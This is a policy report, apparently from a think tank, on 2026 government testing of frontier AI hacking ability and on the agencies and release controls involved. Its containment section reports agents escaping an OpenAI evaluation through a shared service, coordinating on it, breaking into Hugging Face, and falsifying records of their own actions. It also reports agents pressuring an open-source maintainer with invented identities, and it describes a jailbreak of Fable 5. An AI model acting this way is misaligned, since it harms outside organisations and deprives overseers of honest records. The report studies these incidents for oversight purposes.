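The public benchmarks that Epoch AI reviewed mostly test how well models build exploits. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* points out that such tests don't measure how much AI helps defenders. In an earlier RAND test, people given eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025 still found the harder capture-the-flag challenges very difficult. People with no security expertise can now solve all of them with AI agents, so the challenges are no longer a good measure of who can carry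 out an attack.

### A harder range

In April, UK AISI promised tougher ranges, including some with active defences. On December 1, 2026, it published results from the hardest so far, Zero Energy, which it built in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant an attack route. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, with its twelfth run stopped by an unrelated technical fault.

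This answers one of the main objections to The Last Ones, because the models found their own way through a network that nobody had designed to be beatable. A small number of runs is also less of a problem when a model never fails, since 12 successes out of 12 imply a true success rate of at least 78% on this network. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

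The test still had no security team that might notice an intruder on the network and lock it out. Thesis9 also reports that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. If the error was present in every run, repeating the test could not correct for it.

Results from another evaluator, the security company Irregular, suggest that the limits in September may have been evading detection and attacking fully hardened targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded every time on the company's narrow tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws. Its success rate was only 52% on tasks that involved evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, and it never succeeded against a fully hardened target. Although Zero Energy did not test detection, the National Cyber Security Centre treated its result as a reason for organisations to reassess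 their resilience immediately, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

### Keeping the tests contained

A test of hacking ability gives a capable model, with its safeguards off, a hard target and rewards it for breaking in. In July 2026, agents (copies of a model that each use tools to work on a task by themselves) left the test environment of an internal OpenAI evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of these agents on ExploitGym.

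The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they all installed software through the same internal service, which was connected to the internet. Some agents found that they could use this service as a message board and to reach the internet. Researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research investigated on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

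Many of these agents had been stuck on impossible tasks. They could already produce the right flags by a shortcut, but they expected the scoring software to disqualify any flag obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. This was pointless because OpenAI's scoring software did not check for the shortcut, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

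The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools to read more than a thousand very long records, so their counts are approximate. They found that some agents had learned to falsify the record of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated. A tester who uses such a record to check that a model solved a task honestly may therefore be relying on a record the model has altered.

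An OpenAI monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but the staff on duty decided that the evaluation did not have to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the company did not learn of the break-in until about a week after it happened. OpenAI has since promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and much more spending on monitoring.

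Government testers have had the same trouble. Later that month, in 10 of 122 runs of a UK AISI cyber evaluation, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real harm. The institute had given the agents open internet access to download tools, so no breakout was involved. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute was too slow to reconsider that access as models improved.

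Both cases suggest that a locked environment is only as secure as the services connected to it. Testers have to assume that agents that share a server can communicate through it, and if the server can reach the internet, the agents can too. UK AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time and is introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run. It is also adding checks that the intended solution works, because in both incidents, tasks that couldn't be solved as intended had led agents to try stranger methods.

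Tighter isolation makes a test less realistic, since a human attacker can look things up and download tools. For some questions, testers can avoid this problem by simulating everything. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, UK AISI used a language model to simulate the whole network, so that no command reached a real machine. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models in these simulations. The method can show what a model will attempt, but testers still have to run an exploit on real software to find out whether it works.

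## Who should run the tests: cyber, defence or civilian agencies?

A government that wants to test a frontier model's hacking ability needs experienced hackers, staff with security clearances, isolated computers and a developer willing to hand over the model. If the results are alarming, it also needs someone who can warn hospitals, banks and software makers. No single American agency has all of this, so several have to share the work. In 2026 they disagreed about who should lead.

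The NSA could lead a classified process, which is roughly what Executive Order 14409 set up. CAISI could serve as a civilian hub that borrows people and equipment from other agencies through the TRAINS taskforce, as Biden's officials planned in 2024. Or several agencies could run their own tests while ONCD coordinates them from the White House.

| | NSA leads | CAISI hub with TRAINS | ONCD coordinates |
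|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Best on real attacks, but the order's benchmark covers only hacking | Covers hacking, biology and chemistry, but needs partners for secret attack methods | Policy; the testing agencies supply the rest |
| Clearances | Cleared staff and secure buildings already in place | Mostly unclassified work; partners do the rest | Can bring cleared and uncleared testers together |
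| Staff | Large agency, though the order adds no money | $10 million a year and no permanent director | Small policy office with no laboratory |
| Developers' trust | Mixed, because the agency may want to use the model | Fairly good; five developers have signed agreements | Uncertain, because the office is close to the president |
| Conflicts of interest | Also breaks into foreign networks | Its department also promotes American industry | Answers to the president |
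| Warning defenders | Slow when results are classified | Can publish if officials allow it | Can call agencies together but not command them |

### The case for the NSA

The NSA's main advantage is its knowledge of real attacks. If a model breaks into a simulated power company by an unusual route, a civilian tester can record that it got in. An NSA analyst may know that a foreign intelligence service has used that route for years, in which case the model adds little, or that nobody has ever tried it, which would be much more worrying. The analyst also already has a clearance and a secure place to work.

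The Trump administration chose this arrangement for hacking tests. The former official who spoke to CyberScoop in May gave the best argument for it, that intelligence agencies no longer needed companies to explain what a model could do. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, called the NSA's cybersecurity expertise "world-class" and critical to dealing with the models' security risks, but he did so in a letter asking the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA.

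The order gives the NSA's director a great deal of power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, objects that the director both helps to set the standard and judges models by it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The NSA also has a reason to set the threshold low, because it wants access to every model and developers are supposed to share covered models with the government. Nobody outside government could tell whether it had done so, because the threshold is secret.

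Another conflict arises when a test reveals a flaw in real software, since the NSA may want to exploit the flaw before anyone patches it. The NSA publishes security advice, often jointly with CISA, but someone has to remove the classified parts first, which can take longer than defenders have.

### The case for a civilian hub

Developers already know CAISI, and five have agreements with it. Its parent, NIST, is a measurement agency that does not break into networks, so developers have less reason to fear that a test will become an intelligence operation. CAISI also examines biological and chemical dangers, which the order's benchmark does not cover.

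A hub could still draw on the NSA, which is a member of TRAINS. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a May 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes TRAINS as a rapid-response group that would assess models before release. CAISI would be the developer's main contact and would call in codebreakers or biologists as needed. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected CAISI to play a meaningful part in reviews under the June order too, because much of the government's technical expertise is there.

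CAISI has supporters in both parties. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said at a hearing that he would introduce the Great American AI Act to make CAISI permanent, MeriTalk reported. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, want to expand its resources and duties. OpenAI has also asked for a stronger CAISI. This is some evidence that developers trust it, though a company might also prefer a tester with no power over the company.

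However, CAISI is poorly funded for a leading role. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that it is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Obernolte thinks it needs close to $100 million a year. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed that more resources would help.

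Most of the money would probably have to go to staff. Ten full-length runs of Claude Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's range The Last Ones would cost about $850 at the list prices mentioned earlier. But designing a new range and finding the set-up that brings out a model's full ability take skilled people, who could earn far more at the companies whose models they are testing.

CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns lost the job within days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Fall was the third testing chief to leave in about a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. By November the head of NIST was also running the center.

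A civilian agency also has conflicts of interest. The Commerce Department promotes American technology abroad, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has told CAISI to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of it. Civilian control does not guarantee openness either. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the government kept the results internal for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them.

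### The case for coordination from the White House

The Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work under the June order, and none of them can command the others. If the NSA wants to classify a result that CISA wants to send to hospitals, someone above both has to decide, and ONCD was created to settle such disputes. ONCD can also bring in CAISI, which is not a lead agency under the order, and compare the agencies' budgets to check whether two are paying for the same test.

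Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported on October 12, citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official said the move would bring CAISI's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI and was prompted by coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

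In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought this would give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics worried that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued that such work should be left to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

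ONCD can settle a dispute only if the agencies accept its advice or the president backs it. It has no cyber range or testing team, so "shared testing" under ONCD could mean that three agencies each run a small, incomplete test. A coordinator can also start to censor, and by October CAISI's supporters could point to a recent example.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, names Cairncross as one of the officials responsible. CAISI was expected to continue testing and to work with other agencies. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and neither the White House nor CAISI immediately answered Gizmodo's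 questions.

By law the National Cyber Director can only make recommendations to other agencies, so it is odd that he could stop one of them from publishing. One possible explanation is that Cairncross acted in June as one of CAISI's managers, with Lutnick's consent. Reuters, citing a senior Commerce Department official, reported that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage CAISI about six months before October, or around April.

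The Journal's sources described a dispute over agencies' responsibilities. They saw the order as a victory for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, whose department leads much of the work. Other officials believed the order gave a new group a job that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

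Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26, asking that CAISI resume publishing its research on frontier AI models. He argued that outside researchers build on published findings, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. The DeepSeek argument was shrewd, because the administration justified testing as a way to compete with China. Four days later, his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) made the request public. He wanted publication "to the extent possible", which left room for the government to keep some results classified.

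### Did the Kimi K3 report end the halt?

On July 23, six weeks after the Journal's story, CAISI published its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI. The other evidence suggests that officials made an exception to the halt for Chinese models and continued to withhold evaluations of American ones.

On July 17, after the halt but before the Kimi K3 report, NIST (2026) released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. CAISI (2026) based the assessment on its own evaluations and on Z.ai's published results. That earlier release rules out the possibility that the Kimi K3 results appeared only because a British partner wanted to publish them.

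Both July reports were about Chinese open-weight models. Around the time Fall resigned, the administration was reportedly debating whether to restrict Chinese models, which American companies were increasingly using, so officials had a reason to want these results published. GLM-5.2, for example, seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI warned that anyone running it on their own machines could still get round its safeguards.

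It seems unlikely that officials lifted the halt in July, because members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing, and on November 8 the Associated Press still described the center as having stopped. Officials may have formally exempted foreign models from the start, but that fits the Journal's account less well. As Gizmodo relays it, the instruction covered CAISI's reports on its model reviews, with no mention of an exception. CAISI had published an evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, as recently as May, and Budd was worried about losing this kind of report.

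The most likely explanation is therefore that officials approved the two July reports as exceptions. No public document makes clear whether they wrote a general rule for foreign models or decided each case separately.

The exception also revealed some information about the leading American models, because the testers compared Kimi K3 with them. CAISI published no separate report on the American models.

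### What secrecy protects, and what it costs

Some secrecy is necessary. If test questions leak into training data, a high score may mean only that the model has seen the answers. Such a leak may have inflated GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. A published description of an NSA test could reveal attack methods the agency still uses. A tester may also find an unpatched flaw in real software, or learn how a company built an unannounced model.

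Officials who run classified tests can still share some results. Suppose the NSA finds that a new model can break into a common brand of hospital firewall within an hour. A hospital's network manager needs to know that the firewall is at risk, what to switch off until a patch arrives, and how soon she must act. Officials could tell her all of this and keep the rest classified, including the exploit, the prompts and the model's design, which she doesn't need.

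The Kimi K3 assessment, a good example of partial openness, gave defenders results and a warning within a week of the model's release. The former State Department official who complained about the delay over DeepSeek-R1 cited the assessment as proof that American testers can work with allies and publish in days when they have clear direction. Results for an unreleased American model are more sensitive, but CAISI could wait to publish them until the developer releases the model.

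Complete secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Readers can allow for the impossible tasks in ExploitGym and the set-up error in Zero Energy because they know about them. A classified benchmark could have similar faults that the small group with access to it might not notice.

Outsiders also lose an independent check on the results companies report. The halt does more to remove this check than to hide the models' abilities from criminals, because developers already publish their models' hacking scores in system cards. The Associated Press draws a comparison with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. The comparison is imperfect, since crash data cannot help someone attack a hospital, but AI buyers, like car buyers, need results that the manufacturer did not produce.

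Private testers' reports cannot fully replace government ones. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in September that his group had investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's invitation. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI tightly controls who can examine its unreleased models. Outside researchers may publish some findings, such as those about potentially catastrophic risks, but nondisclosure agreements stop them from discussing others. A government tester would be more independent if it could publish without permission from the company or the White House.

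### CISA's missing seat

CISA should be the main link between the testers and the people who have to protect their networks. The June order makes it one of the three leads and directs it to help set up the vulnerability clearinghouse, issue directives to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, and help small organisations get AI security tools. Help getting those tools may matter more than the benchmark to a small utility with no security team.

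CISA took on these duties without new money after losing about a third of its staff in 2025, when the administration cut the federal workforce. It could still send warnings that another agency had prepared, but it would struggle to test models, check what they found and help thousands of small organisations at the same time.

Trump then left CISA out when he announced his AI task force in October. Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the group's duties included coordinating the government's dealings with critical infrastructure operators, which is normally CISA's job. A month later, CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reported experts' warnings that the group could have trouble working with these operators without CISA.

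The omission does not cancel CISA's role under the June order, and the agency's staff may be helping the task force privately. But a hospital that wants to report an attack by an AI agent could now reasonably be unsure whom to call, and it may also worry about the legal risk. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets businesses monitor their systems for threats without breaking wiretap and surveillance rules, and share information about those threats with each other and the government. The law expires in December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

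### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, with Jay Clayton as its chair. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which is part of Michael's department, but none of the four leaders runs CISA, NIST or ONCD.

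Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends on February 12, 2027. The members also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an outside advisory group. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use risks, and the control and accountability of models. These topics are closer to CAISI's duties than to the order's hacking benchmark, so the report could help CAISI's supporters argue for giving it a larger role.

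According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the accord that AI companies' chief executives signed at the White House in September. The companies in effect promised to police themselves, and Trump has called the accord "morally binding". The working group gives Cairncross a part in the task force, though he is not one of its leaders. He also helps oversee CAISI and has a say in which models count as covered, so ONCD is gaining influence over testing without running any tests.

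Michael is responsible for a system that AI companies would use to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. Such a system is clearly needed. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI and other companies disclosed a series of similar escapes, often weeks or months late. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) noted that companies disclosed some of them only after independent researchers had found them. The task force's leaders warned companies in October that they would not tolerate late reports or inadequate fixes, but the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules to back up that warning.

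The Defense Department is an awkward place for such a reporting system. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, so Anthropic would have to report its mistakes to a department that had punished it and might use the information against it. American pilots avoid a similar problem by sending confidential safety reports to NASA instead of their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. CAISI could fill the same role for AI companies. The Defense Department's advantage is that it could act quickly if a report pointed to a foreign government.

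At a meeting on November 12, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting incidents and sharing cybersecurity information. The group also discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. It had not published a plan for dividing the testing among agencies.

### Proposals for dividing the work

Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, and Rounds, the Republican chair of the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to Clayton and Kratsios on October 13. They want CAISI to lead in writing measurable safety and security standards, including for the places where companies test their models. CAISI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories would test models for hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and attempts to escape a test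 environment. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* adds that CAISI would need the budget and expertise to keep pace with new models.

The senators would also open testing to universities and qualified private evaluators, so that it depends less on groups the companies choose. By Johnson's account of the letter, the NSA would help develop standards and test facilities for defensive AI tools, along with research agencies such as the National Science Foundation. This is a much smaller role than Trump gave it in June. The national laboratories have secure computers and staff with security clearances, which would make up for some of what CAISI lacks. But building a second classified hacking team at a laboratory would be wasteful if the NSA's existing team could do the work.

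A second letter from the two senators, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) on November 17, dealt more with defence. They cited decades-old flaws that AI had found in PHP, which runs millions of websites. In October, some governments and companies took their sites offline to patch these flaws. The senators asked the task force to bring in CISA and NIST, among others. NIST would set standards for defensive AI tools and for the agents that search for flaws, and CISA would help critical infrastructure operators adopt the tools. They also proposed a national challenge to shorten the time between discovering a critical flaw and protecting against it effectively. They wanted the task force's plan to assign responsibilities to each agency, with measurable milestones and the money and legal powers to meet them.

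Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would change less. It keeps the classified benchmark and leaves the final decision with cleared federal agencies, but adds independent assessment by federally funded research centres. These centres, which include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are private or university-run institutions that work mainly for the government. The government's approval process for cloud services, FedRAMP, is similar in that an outside assessor examines the service and officials decide whether to authorise it.

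Liu accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money, but says these centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and Defense Department contracts. They also take no money from AI developers, so they have no stake in whether a model gets the label. However, the contracts are also a weakness, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would be choosing assessors it already pays. The centres could catch a faulty test, but they might hesitate to say that their sponsor had set the threshold to suit itself. It would help if NIST or Congress chose the assessors instead.

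Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. At present a regional hospital network cannot tell whether it qualifies for early access to a model, or why a competitor got it first. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does, so the government could publish them without naming any partners. Officials might object to a public list of names because it would show attackers whom to target.

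Others would leave more to the industry. Clayton may let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. He knows this model from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a private body that writes rules for stockbrokers and fines those who break them. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* also favours tests that come from the market, and warns that compulsory government testing could slow American developers and help large companies shut out open-source rivals. An industry body could hire quickly and pay well, but it would have no access to the NSA's secrets, and after the late disclosures of 2026 it would need a strong outside supervisor to be credible.

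On this evidence, the best division of work is close to the one Biden's officials planned. The NSA would run the classified hacking tests, because no civilian agency can match its knowledge of attacks. CAISI would be the developers' main contact, test for other dangers and publish what it safely could. CISA would turn the results into warnings, and ONCD would settle disputes between agencies but would not decide what CAISI publishes. Budd's request for the NSA and CAISI to work together is consistent with this division.

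The plan depends on whether Congress and the White House are willing to rebuild CAISI. With $10 million a year and no permanent director, it would not function as a hub, and developers would soon deal directly with the NSA. Liu's more modest proposal would then be better, since it would at least put a second set of experts inside the classified process. Obernolte's figure of close to $100 million a year would give CAISI slightly more than its British counterpart receives.

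## Is the testing voluntary in practice?

No developer has to join the testing scheme under Executive Order 14409, and Trump said it imposed no licensing requirement when he signed it on June 2, 2026. Within four weeks, his administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of its next ones. Officials controlled the models' release without ordering either company to submit to a test, and CAISI did further testing for both companies before the restrictions ended.

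### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the release. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards for a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic had therefore volunteered for testing before the government issued its directive.

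Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a narrower method. They got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, telling it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

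Lutnick gave no specific reason in the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, made the government's case in public. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon, and he described the export controls as a reluctant last resort.

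Anthropic said Amazon's method essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. After two weeks of tests, the company reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic was judging its own product, but officials could easily have repeated the comparison. If Anthropic is right, attackers could still get elsewhere whatever the shutdown kept them from getting through Amazon's method.

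### What changed before July 1

Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, returned first. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic provide it to a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the controls on Fable 5 in place. This sequence makes some sense, because officials knew who would be using Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. On June 30 he lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

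By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is unclear what standard the old safeguards had failed to meet.

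Anthropic also promised the government more than a repair. It offered:

- expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working beside the government's testers;
- prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks;
- computing power for government testing and research;
- help in writing a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Some of this testing continued earlier work, and no public document makes it a condition of lifting the controls. But Lutnick's June 26 letter mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, just before he relaxed the controls. With its best products off the market, Anthropic was in a poor position to refuse more testing. Lutnick's public explanation was vaguer. He wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

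### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. The department has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but applying one to every foreigner in the world was new.

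The letter cited two legal authorities. One is a regulation on exports that might help military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Neither fully matches the letter's requirements. The regulation concerns particular countries, for example, but Anthropic also needed a licence to serve Canadian civilians.

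It is harder to say whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule would probably apply if Anthropic gave a foreign engineer a copy of Fable's parameters. But an ordinary user sends questions and gets answers without ever seeing the parameters. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

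The government could reply that access eventually gives away the technology, because a rival might train an imitation on the model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule does not cover the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein also suggests that some of the model's answers might be controlled technology, such as information needed to use equipment for cyberattacks. That theory would justify controls on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use, but the letter covered the whole of both models.

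Export law was also an awkward way to address the danger officials described. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable, while a foreign researcher at Anthropic could not have used it to help repair the safeguards.

No court decided whether the controls were lawful. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Four House members, two from each party, had asked Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), including whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice steps in the 2018 act. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control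 bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required.

### OpenAI's limited release

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced three GPT-5.6 models: Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had shown the government what the models could do and, at the government's request, would first release them to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Politico had reported the day before that OpenAI originally planned no such limit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*.

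DW reported that officials were worried foreign militaries or intelligence services could exploit the vulnerabilities such models find. OpenAI called Sol its most capable model for cybersecurity, but said Sol had not built a complete working exploit by itself in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers. The limit also covered Terra, whose overall performance OpenAI compared to that of GPT-5.5, which was already on sale.

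OpenAI complied reluctantly. Sam Altman, its chief executive, introduced the announcement on social media with the words "Bad news". The company said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from network defenders and others. It accepted a short delay as the best way to a wider release while officials worked out a repeatable process.

CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, OpenAI announced that the models would go on general release two days later. A source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, but a White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when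 and how widely to release their models.

### How much of a licence is this?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government now has a licensing system in all but name. He made the case in an August article for the center and again in an October piece in Lawfare, whose title uses the phrase "de facto AI model licensing system." He accepts that no single step created such a system, but says that officials now influence what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it, and that every developer saw what happened to Anthropic.

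Some people with different politics came to a similar view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the June order a de facto preapproval regime and cited the GPT-5.6 restrictions as proof. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), Timothy B. Lee took OpenAI's case as evidence that the policy was not limited to Anthropic.

A driver's licence or a drug approval has several features that can be compared with the two cases.

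| Feature of a licence | Anthropic, June 12–30 | OpenAI, June 26–July 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to get permission | Yes, before serving any foreign person | No, officials made a request |
| Same rule for every developer | No | No |
| Published standard | No | No |
| Formal application | Yes | No |
| Known deadline for a decision | No | No |
| Government say over early users | Yes, through a list attached to Lutnick's letter | Yes, according to Axios |
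| Legal penalty for going ahead anyway | Yes, under export law | No |

Anthropic was under a literal licence requirement for 18 days, although it applied only to that company and began after the models were on sale. The White House official was right that OpenAI needed no legal permission, but OpenAI made its decision two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a competitor. That may have been the main reason to agree, and calling the decision voluntary leaves it out.

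Calling this "licensing" is also too generous in one respect, because a company can usually plan around a licence's conditions and expect approval if it meets them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a published standard to meet, and officials had no deadline for deciding. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the fact.

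The framework that the White House finished in August may have made the process more predictable for companies that have seen it. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that under the framework, officials would keep a model in a high-security environment during the 30-day review, limit which employees could use it and log who did. These rules protect the developer's secrets but do not determine what happens if the developer releases the model over the government's objections.

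The America First Policy Institute, which is sympathetic to Trump, has the opposite worry from Conner's. It thinks a developer could decline voluntary testing and deprive the government of early access. The two June cases suggest that declining would be hard for a large American company that sells access to its models over the internet. It is easier for developers of open-weight models.

### The need for an emergency power

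Suppose someone posts a universal jailbreak for a public model on a Saturday morning, and by noon criminals are using it to hack hospitals. The developer thinks the reports are exaggerated and wants to keep serving its customers. Congress could not pass a law in time, and an agency would need months to write a regulation, so someone in government would have to be able to restrict the model that day.

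Even the main critics of the June controls accept that the government may need the power to restrict a model. Conner thinks Congress may need to give the president a clear, temporary power to do so, and allows that another administration might have acted against Mythos as Trump's did. Anthropic said on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed such a power earlier that month, with outside assessment of the model and protection against political favouritism.

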